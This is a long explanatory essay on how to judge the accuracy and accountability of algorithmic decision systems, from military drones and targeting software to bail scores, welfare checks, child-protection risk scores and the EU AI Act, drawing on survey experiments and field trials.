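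Preferring one of two drones is weaker than approving of it. Someone can dislike autonomous weapons and still prefer one to a pilot who will kill more bystanders. Respondents who answered "neither" had to pick one anyway, so the 61 percent includes people who wanted no strike at all. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

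The same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann repeated the experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China for *Mind over Metal* (2026). According to a summary by the Peace Research Center Prague, information about risk had a similar effect in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Overall support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

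### After civilians die

None of those respondents learned what happened when the drone fired. *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh, 2015) argues that precise weapons make people expect fewer civilian deaths and tolerate them less. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) describes an experiment that measured opinion before and after an attack.

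Respondents read about a planned US attack on insurgents in Pakistan, with one of four descriptions of the weapon and its record. They said whether they approved. All of them then learned that the attack had killed the insurgents and also some civilians, and said how much the US should pay the victims' families:

| Attack | Civilian share of deaths in similar attacks | Disapproval beforehand (1 to 4) | Change in satisfaction afterwards (5-point scale) | Average compensation |
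|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with accurate missiles | 3% | 2.36 | −0.63 | about $30,000 |
| Piloted aircraft with accurate missiles | 3% | 2.32 | −0.59 | about $27,000 |
| Bombs from high altitude | 35% | 3.01 | +0.09 | about $28,000 |
| Bombs from high altitude | 50% | 3.14 | +0.09 | about $27,000 |

The findings of Rosendorf and Walsh are compatible, and both effects appear in this experiment. A good record won support before the attack but made the deaths look avoidable afterwards. People can easily imagine a drone operator watching live video, seeing a child and waiting, whereas a bomb dropped from high altitude can miss for reasons nobody controls, such as the wind.

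The backlash is real but modest. People who read about accurate missiles were more satisfied to begin with, so their satisfaction could drop more without leaving them angrier than the others. The compensation figures are a more direct comparison, and the drone group was more generous by only two or three thousand dollars. The group who read about an equally accurate piloted aircraft wasn't more generous at all. Walsh and Schulzke think even a remote risk to a pilot makes Americans less willing to pay for civilian deaths.

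A second experiment, about drone strikes in Yemen, found that people also expect planners to use the accuracy they have. Support fell when planners couldn't be sure that everyone they killed would be a fighter, and this mattered more than whether the insurgents had attacked the United States.

Walsh and Schulzke also looked for the moral hazard that worried Kaag and Kreps. Respondents were between 10 and 20 percent less likely to support an attack if they read that good alternatives existed, and the drop was similar for drones, piloted aircraft and ground troops. Drones didn't make respondents indifferent to the alternatives, but political leaders may think differently because they have more to gain from a quick success.

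Studies may overstate some effects of drones on public support, because a respondent who reads that an army chose drones may infer that the area is too dangerous for soldiers and react to the danger. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, ran three experiments in which the weather determined whether the army used drones or ground troops, and found no difference in support between the two. Their result casts doubt on whether drones themselves appeal to the public. It has less bearing on the finding about misidentification, because Rosendorf and colleagues told respondents the risks directly.

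A reputation for restraint may soften public backlash over civilian deaths. A 2021 survey experiment, *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes*, found that the public could absolve a country of moral blame for these deaths when it used strikes for limited battlefield aims and accepted multilateral constraints on their use.

The backlash also depends on people hearing about the deaths. People who are told only that the weapons are accurate may support their use. US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates in 2025, so it can benefit from the reputation of precise weapons with less risk of a backlash.

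### When nobody could have known

People usually hold the maker or user of a machine responsible for what it does because one of them could have known what it would do. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that if the machine goes on learning, perhaps neither could. He thought it unjust to blame people for behaviour they can't predict or control.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow considers an autonomous weapon that kills surrendering soldiers. The programmers can say that they disclosed the risk and that the weapon's choices went beyond what they programmed. The commander can say that she didn't pick the target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless. Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for each death, so he concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

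Better accuracy may make it harder to hold anyone accountable. A commander who uses a weapon that misidentifies one target in five is reckless, and a court could find her so. If the weapon misidentifies one in 10,000, her decision looks reasonable, and when the weapon kills a family, it may be hard to find anyone who did something wrong. The original mistake may also be years old. Responsible Statecraft reports that Laurie Blank of Emory University uses "temporal accountability collapse" for errors that people make while training a model, long before a strike.

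Sparrow's critics reply that armies have always shared out responsibility. Schulzke argues that programmers and commanders are accountable if they fail to do what is necessary to prevent harm. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from the US military studies centre DKI APCSS, places AI in a long line of weapons, starting with long-range artillery, that put distance between soldiers and the people they kill. It argues that AI speeds up this trend without fundamentally changing the moral structure behind it. Simpson and Müller deny that responsibility is the crucial question.

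These replies deal well with recklessness but less well with the one mistaken attack in 10,000. For that case, a government could compensate victims without looking for a culprit, as some countries do for rare vaccine injuries. Because it can predict roughly how often such mistakes will happen, it can accept liability in advance. This would satisfy people who mainly want victims looked after, but not Sparrow, who wants a person to answer for the killing.

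### Blame for the nearest person

Organisations sometimes blame the wrong person for a failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator takes the blame despite having had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

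One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots mishandled the plane and lost control. Much of the public discussion focused on their errors. But reliable automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over just as the speed readings failed. As a system becomes more reliable, its operators get less practice, and the cases left to them become more unusual.

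The law can follow the same pattern. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided the company wasn't criminally liable. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking away from the road, so some of the blame was fair, but Uber had given one person the dull job of watching a car that nearly always drove itself.

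*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) found that Americans blamed a drone's operator less for civilian deaths as the drone became more autonomous. Elish's worry that blame will shift to the operator may therefore apply more to employers and prosecutors, who have reasons to want a named person to blame, than to the public.

### Checking a system that is usually right

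Many organisations respond to worries about mistakes by having a person approve each decision. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, weakens this check. The reviewer may follow bad advice from the system, or fail to act because the system gave no warning.

A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite in *What is Human in Judgment*, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is understandable. A reviewer who checks 200 cases a day will see, on average, two mistakes a day if the system is wrong once in 100 cases, but only one every 50 working days if it is wrong once in 10,000. With the more accurate system, she could approve everything without reading it and be right 99.99 percent of the time.

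An organisation may gain less from a more accurate system than the error rates suggest, because reviewers who trust the system may catch fewer of its mistakes. Suppose a system is wrong in 10 percent of cases and a reviewer catches half of its mistakes, leaving 5 percent of cases wrong. A new system is wrong in only 4 percent, but the reviewer trusts it more and catches only a tenth of its mistakes, leaving 3.6 percent. The system's own error rate has fallen by 60 percent, but the error rate after review has fallen by only 28 percent. If the new system were wrong in 6 percent of cases and the reviewer stopped checking altogether, the public would be worse off than under the old system.

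Training may make people less likely to follow an AI's wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues showed aircraft to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants decided whether each plane was friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. The cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. But the public had taken the test three years earlier, and identifying planes in a survey is very different from identifying them in combat.

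People can also trust a system too little. Both groups failed to switch to correct advice in about 45 percent of the trials, which Kahn and colleagues count as aversion to algorithms. That figure probably overstates distrust, because it seems to include people whose first answer was already right. Still, undue distrust can be deadly. By the researchers' account, the computer system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected its output and shot down the plane, killing 290 people.

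The reviewer's superiors largely determine whether she really checks. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that time pressure and automation bias turn supervision into "rubber-stamping". Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures tell soldiers to trust a system more than it deserves, whoever wrote the procedures is at fault. They think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to check Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and attribute the results to the levels of confidence that commanders accepted. On either account, senior officers set the standard, and blaming the person who pressed the button would excuse them.

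### One complaint against a 99 percent average

Suppose a welfare agency stops 10,000 people's payments and is right in 99 percent of cases. One of those people, a cleaner, says she never earned the wages in her file. An official replies that the system is 99 percent accurate.

The official is right that before anyone looks at her case, the chance of a mistake is 1 percent. But 100 people have wrongly lost their payments, and they are far more likely than the other 9,900 to have evidence of it. With invented figures:

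| What the agency knows | Wrongly cut off | Rightly cut off | Chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the decision | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| The person complains | 60 | 540 | 10% |
| She sends bank statements that contradict the file | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| The employer confirms that she never worked there | 45 | 5 | 90% |

By the last row, the agency is probably wrong about her. It can't answer her by citing its average, because that average describes everyone it cut off, and she now belongs to a much smaller group. The agency could find half of its mistakes by checking only 100 sets of bank statements.

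An official can reasonably ask for stronger evidence of a mistake as a system becomes more accurate. If the agency were right in 99.9 percent of cases, the chance of a mistake would be only about 9 percent given the same bank statements, and about 47 percent given the employer's letter. But the official should still look at the evidence, because even a 9 percent chance that a family has wrongly lost its income justifies a phone call.

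An average error rate may also understate the chance that the system was wrong about a particular complainant. If the software often confuses people who share a name and a birthday, and the cleaner is one of them, that chance may have been 20 percent before she sent anything. If the agency calculates its accuracy from successful appeals, each complaint it dismisses also makes the system look more accurate, which makes the next one easier to dismiss.

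Something like this happened in Britain with Horizon, ordinary accounting software used by the Post Office. It showed money missing from local branches, and courts convicted more than 900 people who ran them, many based on its figures. The Post Office insisted that the system was robust, and English courts presume that a computer works properly unless there is evidence that it doesn't. In a 2019 trial, the Post Office's expert used averages across branches to argue that bugs were very unlikely to explain the claimants' losses. The judge rejected that reasoning, and Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024. Horizon probably handled most transactions correctly, but that was little help in deciding whether it had got a particular branch's accounts wrong.

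### Are machines easier to hold to account?

There is a good case that software should make accountability easier. Kleinberg and three colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that a human decision-maker can hide a bad motive or be unaware of it, whereas investigators can examine an algorithm's data and target variable if the law requires organisations to keep the records. Investigators can also rerun the model with one fact changed, such as a defendant's race. They can't run the same test on a judge, who would remember the first sentencing.

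Tests exposed the bias in the health software and in British police face matching. In both cases, this made the responsible organisation *more* answerable, because it could no longer say it didn't know. False matches by detectives who look through photographs by eye would be much harder to measure.

This advantage depends on someone keeping the records and letting outsiders see them. The US military couldn't tell whether AI had played a part in the strike that killed the student in Iraq, and the Pentagon's Minab inquiry was still unpublished in late November. An unlogged system run by a secretive organisation may be harder to examine than a clerk, who can at least testify. Even good logs don't determine who should answer for what they record, so an organisation needs to name that person before anything goes wrong.

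### What appeals, explanations and human review can repair

An appeal can correct a mistake about one person if she knows about the decision, has evidence and can wait. In the earlier example of the welfare agency, better software wrongly stopped 1,600 people's payments. If half of them appeal and three-quarters of those win, 600 get their money back after weeks without it, and the other 1,000 never do. Appeals can't help someone killed by mistake. They also miss most false negatives, because a patient whom a hospital's software wrongly passes over for extra help may never learn that it assessed her.

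An explanation gives someone a fact to dispute. If officials tell the cleaner "you earned £900 in March" instead of just "the system found an overpayment", she can contest the figure. Explanations can also mislead, because a list of the main factors behind a score may sound convincing even when the score is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. If the facts are right but the rule is bad, officials still owe her an explanation, but it can't put her case right.

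Human review is most useful when the reviewer has information the software lacked, such as the employer's letter, along with the time to read it and the authority to overrule the decision. A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it will mostly repeat the decision. Even a careful reviewer can't change how many people the agency investigates or what it counts as an overpayment, because those choices were made before she received the case.

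Ben Green, who ran the loan and bail experiments with Chen, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he concludes that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. The policies can then make faulty systems seem safe to adopt and let agencies and vendors shift blame to front-line staff. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before it starts.

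That is a demanding standard, and an agency could fairly ask whether anyone has tested its existing staff so strictly. The standard is easier to defend where mistakes are hard to undo. A quick appeal is usually enough if a platform wrongly removes a holiday photo, but when the police jail someone or an army fires a missile, the checks have to work beforehand.

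## Which evaluations can tell fewer errors from better outcomes?

An agency that asks a vendor for evidence will usually get an accuracy figure from test data. Finding out whether people end up better off takes longer and costs more, and few organisations do it.

Evaluations differ in how much of a decision they cover. Here they are from narrowest to widest, using the gardener's bank:

| Evaluation | Question | What it misses |
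|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test data | Does the model predict missed payments among past borrowers? | Whether new applicants resemble past ones |
| Accuracy in use | Does it predict missed payments among this year's borrowers? | The applicants the bank refused, and what loan officers do with the score |
| Quality of decisions | Do officers who see the score refuse fewer reliable customers and accept fewer unreliable ones? | Whether a loan helps the borrower |
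| Effects on people | A year later, are applicants better off than similar applicants whose officers didn't see the score? | Whether the bank now assesses far more people |
| Total harm | Across everyone the bank deals with, did harm go up or down? | How to weigh one kind of harm against another |

A good result in one row doesn't guarantee a good result in the next. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* mentions the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospital patients. In another case, randomly chosen caseworkers got a tool that suggested the best programme for each jobseeker, and they mostly ignored it.

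Not every system needs the widest evaluation. At the eye clinic, where nothing changed except who read the photographs, accuracy in use was enough.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a bank lends to 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of the borrowers default. Nobody knows how many of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted. It could be anywhere from none to all of them, so the default rate if the bank had lent to everyone could be anything from 3 to 43 percent. If a new model rates half of the refused applicants as safe, the bank's records can't show whether it is right.

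Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It affects courts as well as lenders. It also affects platforms, which never find out how much harm a removed post would have caused. Refused applicants might have behaved differently from accepted ones with similar files, because a loan officer may have refused some of them for good reasons that aren't in the file.

Rambachan and colleagues suggest stating how different the unseen cases could plausibly be and reporting a range. If the bank is confident that refused applicants would default between one and four times as often as accepted ones, the overall default rate is between 5 and 11 percent. The researchers tried this approach on personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. Ignoring this possible difference would have made a credit score appear more accurate for people with higher incomes. They calculated how different the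 unseen applicants would have to be for that gap to disappear, so that readers could judge whether such a difference was likely.

Collecting the missing outcomes is better where possible. The US tax agency has audited a random sample of taxpayers, so it has results for people it would not otherwise have audited. A bank could lend to a small random sample of people below its threshold, as the Nigerian lender did on a larger scale.

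Using a system also changes the data. After New York's bail reform, courts released many more people, and the average risk among those released rose. A score validated on the earlier, more cautious releases was now being used on a different group. Staff may also change what they measure. According to research cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems*, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals lowered its standard of review to keep reporting high accuracy.

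### Following a score to its effects

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems*, a 2025 working paper by Lydia Liu, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Angela Zhou and more than 30 others, proposes treating the introduction of a predictive system as a policy intervention, like a new drug or a job-training scheme. It describes a chain in which facts about a person produce a score, the score influences a decision, and the decision affects an outcome. An accuracy test compares the score with the outcome, but it doesn't show whether the score changed any decisions or whether those decisions affected the outcome.

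Researchers can study each link separately, such as how judges respond to a score or how bail affects defendants, or they can compare outcomes before and after a court adopts the software. Randomised trials give the most credible answers, but the paper acknowledges that many organisations can't run them and will have to use weaker comparisons. It also recommends comparing the system with what the organisation would otherwise do, such as follow fixed priority rules, and counting the full cost of building and maintaining the system.

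The chain helps explain a disappointing trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The county tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history to predict whether they will miss court or commit a new crime if released. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only when the case number was even. The judge then decided whether to require cash bail, money a person must deposit before going free.

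Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how such a trial gets around the missing outcomes. Because the case numbers were effectively random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge releases more of these people in one group, the judge must have needlessly demanded bail from fewer of them in that group.

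The interim data covered about 945 people in each group, and the judge released 705 in each without cash bail:

| Released without cash bail | Judge didn't see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Committed a new crime | 211 | 202 |
| Didn't | 494 | 503 |

With the score, the judge wrongly released 9 fewer people and correctly released 9 more, which implies about 9 fewer needless demands for bail. That makes roughly 18 fewer mistakes among 945 people, which could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data, found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy. Following the score's recommendations automatically would generally have done worse, mainly by demanding bail from more people who didn't need it.

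*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. The scores influenced decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new crime, 45 percent were released without cash bail when the score was available, compared with 58 percent when it wasn't. But the share of people who committed a new crime didn't change significantly (28 percent in the group with scores and 27 percent in the group without), and neither did missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

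Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score didn't separate high-risk people from low-risk people very well in Dane County, and bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5 percent of those arrested. If the second is right, even a perfect score could have done little good, because the decision it was meant to improve hardly affected the outcome.

The same officials handled cases with and without scores in the trial, so they may have carried over what they learned from one kind of case to the other. This weakness is hard to avoid. The simulation of judges mentioned earlier, from *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, used data from this trial to study such biases.

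### Fewer injured children in Colorado

The most encouraging field experiment comes from child protection. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to a large county in Colorado, a team of about five social workers decides whether to investigate. The county gave the teams a score from 1 to 20 for each child's predicted risk of entering foster care within two years. The score mostly summarised the family's past contact with the agency, which the workers could already look up.

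Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly assigned whether each household's score was available. The trial covered 4,681 children and ran for 17 months from November 2020. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again, so the comparison group stayed without scores throughout. Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which was a good choice because the agency's own records of removals and investigations partly reflect its workers' decisions.

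Children whose teams could see the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit, including visits for injuries and drug exposure, was 0.05 standard deviations lower. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in 22 for the index and one time in 15 for injuries. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. The result is good evidence that the score helped, but it needs repeating elsewhere.

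The teams didn't investigate more families overall, so the number of investigations can't explain the result. More surprisingly, they didn't investigate more of the children with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score saved them the work of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what the caller had just reported. An evaluator who only checked how often the teams followed the score might have concluded that it was useless.

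Grimon and Mills estimate that investigating families purely by score would probably have done worse. Workers knew what the caller had alleged, information the software didn't have. When workers didn't see the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children. Showing them the score seemed to remove most of this gap, but the trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of the change is uncertain.

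### Why Virginia's judges departed from the scores

Virginia began using risk scores in criminal sentencing in the early 2000s, hoping to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders who were eligible for a score with those who weren't, before and after the change. This design can separate the effect of the scores from statewide trends if outcomes for the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

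Judges responded to the scores. Nonviolent offenders who scored just low enough to be recommended for a sentence without prison or jail were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above the cut-off, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But people with high scores got longer sentences, so total imprisonment for nonviolent offenders didn't change. There was also no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The final published version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) also reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

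Part of the reason was age. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they get high scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. After courts introduced the scores, young defendants became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones. If judges had fully followed the recommendations, the increase would have been 15 points. An evaluation that treated every departure from the score as a mistake would have counted this leniency against the judges.

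Virginia's experience suggests that judges have goals besides preventing crime. In a simulation like the one by Kleinberg and colleagues, decisions that serve those goals may look like poor prediction. The state's separate score for sex offenders was meant to allow longer sentences for high-risk offenders, but sentences fell overall, perhaps because a low score gave judges some political cover for being lenient.

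### An evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a city tows uninsured cars, and its officers check number plates by hand. The city is considering software that reads plates from street cameras, compares them with insurers' records and estimates the probability that each car is uninsured. Some mistakes are unavoidable because insurers update their records late.

Before the trial starts, the city publishes a threshold of 90 percent for towing and promises not to change it during the trial. It also lists three realistic alternatives: keep the officers, stop towing, or use the software but first send each owner a letter allowing two weeks to buy insurance or prove they have it. The city has 80 similar districts and randomly assigns 20 to each of the four options for a year. Where it can, it gives neighbouring districts the same option because people drive across boundaries.

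The city council then agrees on weights. It counts $1,000 of harm when the city tows an insured car, and $8,000 for each crash caused by an uninsured driver. Towing an uninsured car also does harm, because the owner may be unable to get to work, and the council puts this at $400. It decides in advance to end towing by software if total harm turns out higher than with the officers. The results are:

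| | No towing | Officers | Software | Software, letter first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars towed | 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 |
| Towed by mistake | 0 | 100 | 150 | 10 |
| Error rate among tows | – | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Towed correctly | 0 | 900 | 2,850 | 490 |
| Crashes caused by uninsured drivers | 230 | 170 | 150 | 155 |
| Total harm | $1.84m | $1.82m | $2.49m | $1.45m |

The software halves the officers' error rate but raises total harm by 37 percent. The extra mistakes account for only $50,000 of the increase. Correctly towing another 1,950 cars adds $780,000, and preventing 20 crashes subtracts $160,000. If the city had left out the harm from correct tows, the software would have appeared to do $110,000 less harm than the officers.

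The city also has to find the mistakes. Of the 150 owners whose insured cars it towed with the software, 60 win an appeal. Counting only those would give an error rate of 2 percent, so the city instead asks insurers to check a random 300 of the towed cars. Of these, 15 turn out to have been insured, which gives the correct rate of 5 percent. The city still tracks appeals, including how long people wait for their cars and whether they get their fees back.

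Breaking the results down by group shows that people in the poorest third of households lost 500 cars with the officers and 1,800 with the software. The council's $400 may also be too low for someone who can't afford a taxi to work.

The city can't be sure that the software prevented any crashes compared with the officers, since 150 and 170 are close enough that the difference could be due to chance. But the software towed three times as many cars as the officers did, which is too large a difference to be due to chance.

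The council's weights are debatable, so the city should publish how much the answer depends on them. The software does less harm than the officers only if a correct tow costs its owner less than about $56, or if a crash costs more than $41,500. It does less harm than the letters only if a crash costs more than about $217,000. Someone can therefore disagree with the council about the cost of a crash and still accept that letters are the better choice. The figures leave out what each option costs to run.

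Without the rule for ending the trial, officials could expand the scheme by pointing to the halved error rate, a true and impressive statistic that the software's supporters will be able to quote. Coston and colleagues similarly argue that ethics checklists can encourage people to "deploy by default" by having them confirm that they have completed every step before release. They would rather ask whether a model is appropriate for the job at all.

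### What the EU's AI Act requires

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Developers must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. High-risk uses include credit scoring, some decisions about public benefits, and several kinds of police work, such as face recognition. Ordinary content moderation isn't on the list, and the Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

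Article 27 comes closer to requiring an evaluation of outcomes. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and lenders that score people's credit must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. They must say how often they intend to use the system, whom it is likely to affect and what harm it might do. They must also describe the human oversight and what they will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The intended frequency of use is valuable because a regulator can later compare it with the actual number of decisions.

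But this assessment is a forecast, and the article doesn't require a trial, a comparison with other options or a count of the harm afterwards. Elsewhere, the Act requires developers to monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents, but thousands of correct decisions that each did a little harm probably wouldn't qualify. The invented city could meet the accuracy requirement and complete the assessment without learning that total harm had risen.

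The delay until 2 December 2027 covers all the uses listed above, not just credit scoring. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

### When nobody can run a trial

An army can randomly choose which units get new targeting software first, even though it can't randomly choose which villages to bomb. Armies rarely equip every unit at once, so some will have to wait anyway. Researchers could compare civilian deaths in the areas where equipped units operate with deaths in the areas where units are still waiting. If the government loosens its rules on strikes in the meantime, the change will affect both groups, so the comparison would avoid the confusion in Somalia between the effects of rules and software. Delaying the software for the sake of a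 comparison would be wrong if there were already strong evidence that it saved civilians.

The researchers should count deaths per month as well as deaths per strike, or they will miss any additional deaths caused by an increase in strikes. They would also need nearly 700 strikes with the software and as many without it to distinguish reliably between one strike in seven harming civilians and one in five. The US carried out far more strikes than that in Iran, but Maven supported almost all of them, leaving very few without it for comparison.

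The casualty figures have to come from someone other than the army, which may not know whom it killed and has an interest in a low count. Hospital records, local journalists and groups such as Airwars can provide an independent count, as the hospital records did in Colorado. The counting method should stay the same before and after the army adopts the software, because a more thorough search will find more deaths even if nothing else has changed.

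Finally, the army needs to record which strikes used AI. Each strike's file could note which software flagged the target, the score, the threshold and how long a person spent checking the target. Publishing this immediately might help the enemy, but an inspector with security clearance could read the files and publish totals later. This seems a modest request, since planners already keep a file on each target.

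An army can also test its software without risk to anyone. It could take old target files, add some in which a military building has since become a school, give them all to teams with and without the software, and count how many of the added files each team catches. This would measure the quality of decisions under conditions close to those before the Minab strike. It wouldn't show whether commanders who trust the software approve more strikes.

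### What data can't decide

Dozens of US jurisdictions use the score that Dane County tested. In four Utah counties, judges received it in a random half of 9,855 cases. They released 24 percent of people without cash bail when they saw the score, compared with 18 percent when they didn't. Whether this was an improvement depends on how bad it is to demand money from someone who didn't need the pressure, compared with how bad it is to release someone who then commits a crime.

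*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the Utah results with many different weights. It divides people into four types: those who would not be rearrested with or without bail, those who would be rearrested either way, those for whom bail would prevent a rearrest, and those for whom it would lead to one. The worse a reader thinks bail is in itself, the wider the range of other assumptions under which the judges did better with the score. So two people who accept every number from the trial could still disagree about whether to keep the score, because they differ on how bad bail is.

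The choice of measure can determine the result before anyone collects data, which Recht calls "metrical determinism". In the towing scheme, the software does better than the officers on average error rate but worse on the council's total. A total can also hide who is harmed, as in the earlier example of the hospital that accepts missed stomach cancers in exchange for mended ankles.

Even an undisputed result applies to a particular place and time. The Colorado county was mostly white and made its decisions in teams, and another agency might use the same score differently. A trial also cannot show that an organisation has the right to do what it is testing. Even if the letters do the least harm, a resident could still object to cameras reading every number plate.
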